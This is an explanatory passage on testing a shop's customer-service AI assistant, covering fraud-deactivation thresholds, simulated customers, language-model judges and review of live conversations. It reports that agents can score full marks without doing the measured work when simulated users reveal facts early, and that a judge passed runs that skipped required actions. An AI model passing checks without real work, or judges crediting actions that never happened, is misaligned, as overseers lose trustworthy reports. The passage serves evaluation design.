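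The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does when it becomes suspicious. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent has to find couriers who split fraudulent refunds with regular customers, then deactivate the couriers and ban the customers. Wrongly deactivating an honest courier loses about $384, while missing a fraudulent partnership costs about $140 in refunds. Ignoring the task's fixed review fee, the agent should therefore deactivate a courier only if it is more than about 73% sure the courier is committing fraud. An assistant that only asks who placed an order can act on much weaker evidence.

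A shop should also report missed fraud and missed harassment separately. Y might find nearly all the fraud but little of the harassment, and a combined total would hide this because there are far more fraud cases.

### Simulated customers

Running thousands of test conversations with people would be slow and expensive, so most researchers use simulated users. A simulated customer can spoil this test by mentioning the gift note in the first message. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found that revealing facts too early was the most common way for simulated users to break their instructions. One simulated user gave a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either.

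Jain and Sandhu tested one agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 customer-service tasks with seven different models simulating the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across these simulated users. The simulated user made a mistake in 24.4% of the successful runs. Revealing facts early hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful runs it saved the agent about one tool call on average. An agent can therefore get full marks without doing the part of the task that the test was meant to measure.

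For the matched versions, the shop should write the important messages in advance and fix the turn at which each appears. A model playing the customer can still improvise answers to the assistant's questions, using a list of facts it may reveal when asked. If the assistant asks about the address or the note before its scheduled turn, the customer should answer, and the shop should count that as an early success. A program should discard any run in which the customer reveals either one early without being asked.

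Simulated customers also behave differently from real ones. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete retail support tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than the people. For US participants, the agent's success rate with people differed from its rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels. The agent did better with people than with simulated users on the hardest tasks and worse on moderately difficult ones. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using the same simulated runs they compared with the human results.

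The differences between groups are more worrying. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the simulation was also less accurate. A test with polite, standard English might therefore miss the customers whom the assistant understands least. People who are afraid may also hint at the problem or write very little. The shop should vary the wording of the cases and have people play the customer in some of them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes a suitable comparison by replacing the simulated users with people and keeping the agent and scoring the same. For harassment cases, the shop could ask specialists to write and play the customer so that survivors aren't asked to relive their experiences.

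### Model judges

A program can check the logs for refunds, account locks and record lookups. But someone has to understand the conversation to judge whether a question could change the next step or whether a reply contains residue. With thousands of replies to judge, the shop will probably use another language model.

Judges can be reliable on average and still disagree about which assistant is better. In the MIRAGE study, the main judge's scores for agents' reasoning correlated closely with human scores (0.92). But when GPT-5.1 judged a sample of the same reasoning, its ranking of the eight models on shopping tasks correlated only 0.62 with the main judge's. The researchers ran this comparison twice and reported the higher figure.

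A judge may also accept a claim that an action happened when it didn't. Jain and Sandhu found 54 runs in which a simulated user had skipped a required action, and in 23 of these the judge passed the user on every criterion. The shop should therefore use the logs wherever possible and the judge only for what can't be checked in them.

The judge should read the conversation only up to the reply it is grading, and shouldn't be told which version it is reading or what really happened. If it is told that a former partner sent the parcel, it will treat an early refund as careless even if the customer had not yet said anything unusual. Two people should also label a sample independently, so that the shop knows how much disagreement to expect. In *AFVE-Bench*, trained annotators agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the old framing was still visible.

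### Checking live conversations

Test cases cover only the situations their writers thought of, so the shop also needs to review real conversations. False alarms are easy to find there, because the customer usually replies that they did place the order. Misses are much harder to find, because a customer who gets a refund has little reason to object, and a parcel from a former partner may be recorded only as a return.

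A random sample contains few of the conversations that the assistant wrongly left alone. In the example, assistant X leaves 9,335 conversations alone, and 120 of those needed reopening. If staff read 300 of them at random, they would find about four of the 120. They can find more by focusing on conversations with warning signs, such as an order from a new device, a later card dispute or a second unfamiliar parcel. They still need some random cases, because customers without these signs may have serious problems too. When the shop estimates the overall miss rate, it has to correct for having read more of the suspicious conversations.

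The shop can also replay a saved conversation in a test system that can't issue real refunds, replacing the refund opening with a neutral one. This shows how the assistant responds to a real customer's wording. The replay becomes less reliable once the assistant's reply differs from the saved one, because the customer's next message was responding to the saved reply.

Some of these conversations will contain disclosures of abuse. Only a small, trained group should read them, with names and addresses removed. If these reviewers find a customer who may still be in danger, they need a safe way to pass the case to someone who can help, rather than an automatic follow-up email.

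The shop should repeat the matched test whenever it changes the model, the menu or the assistant's instructions. A later model may have been trained on any published case, so the shop should keep some cases private and write new ones from the misses that staff find.
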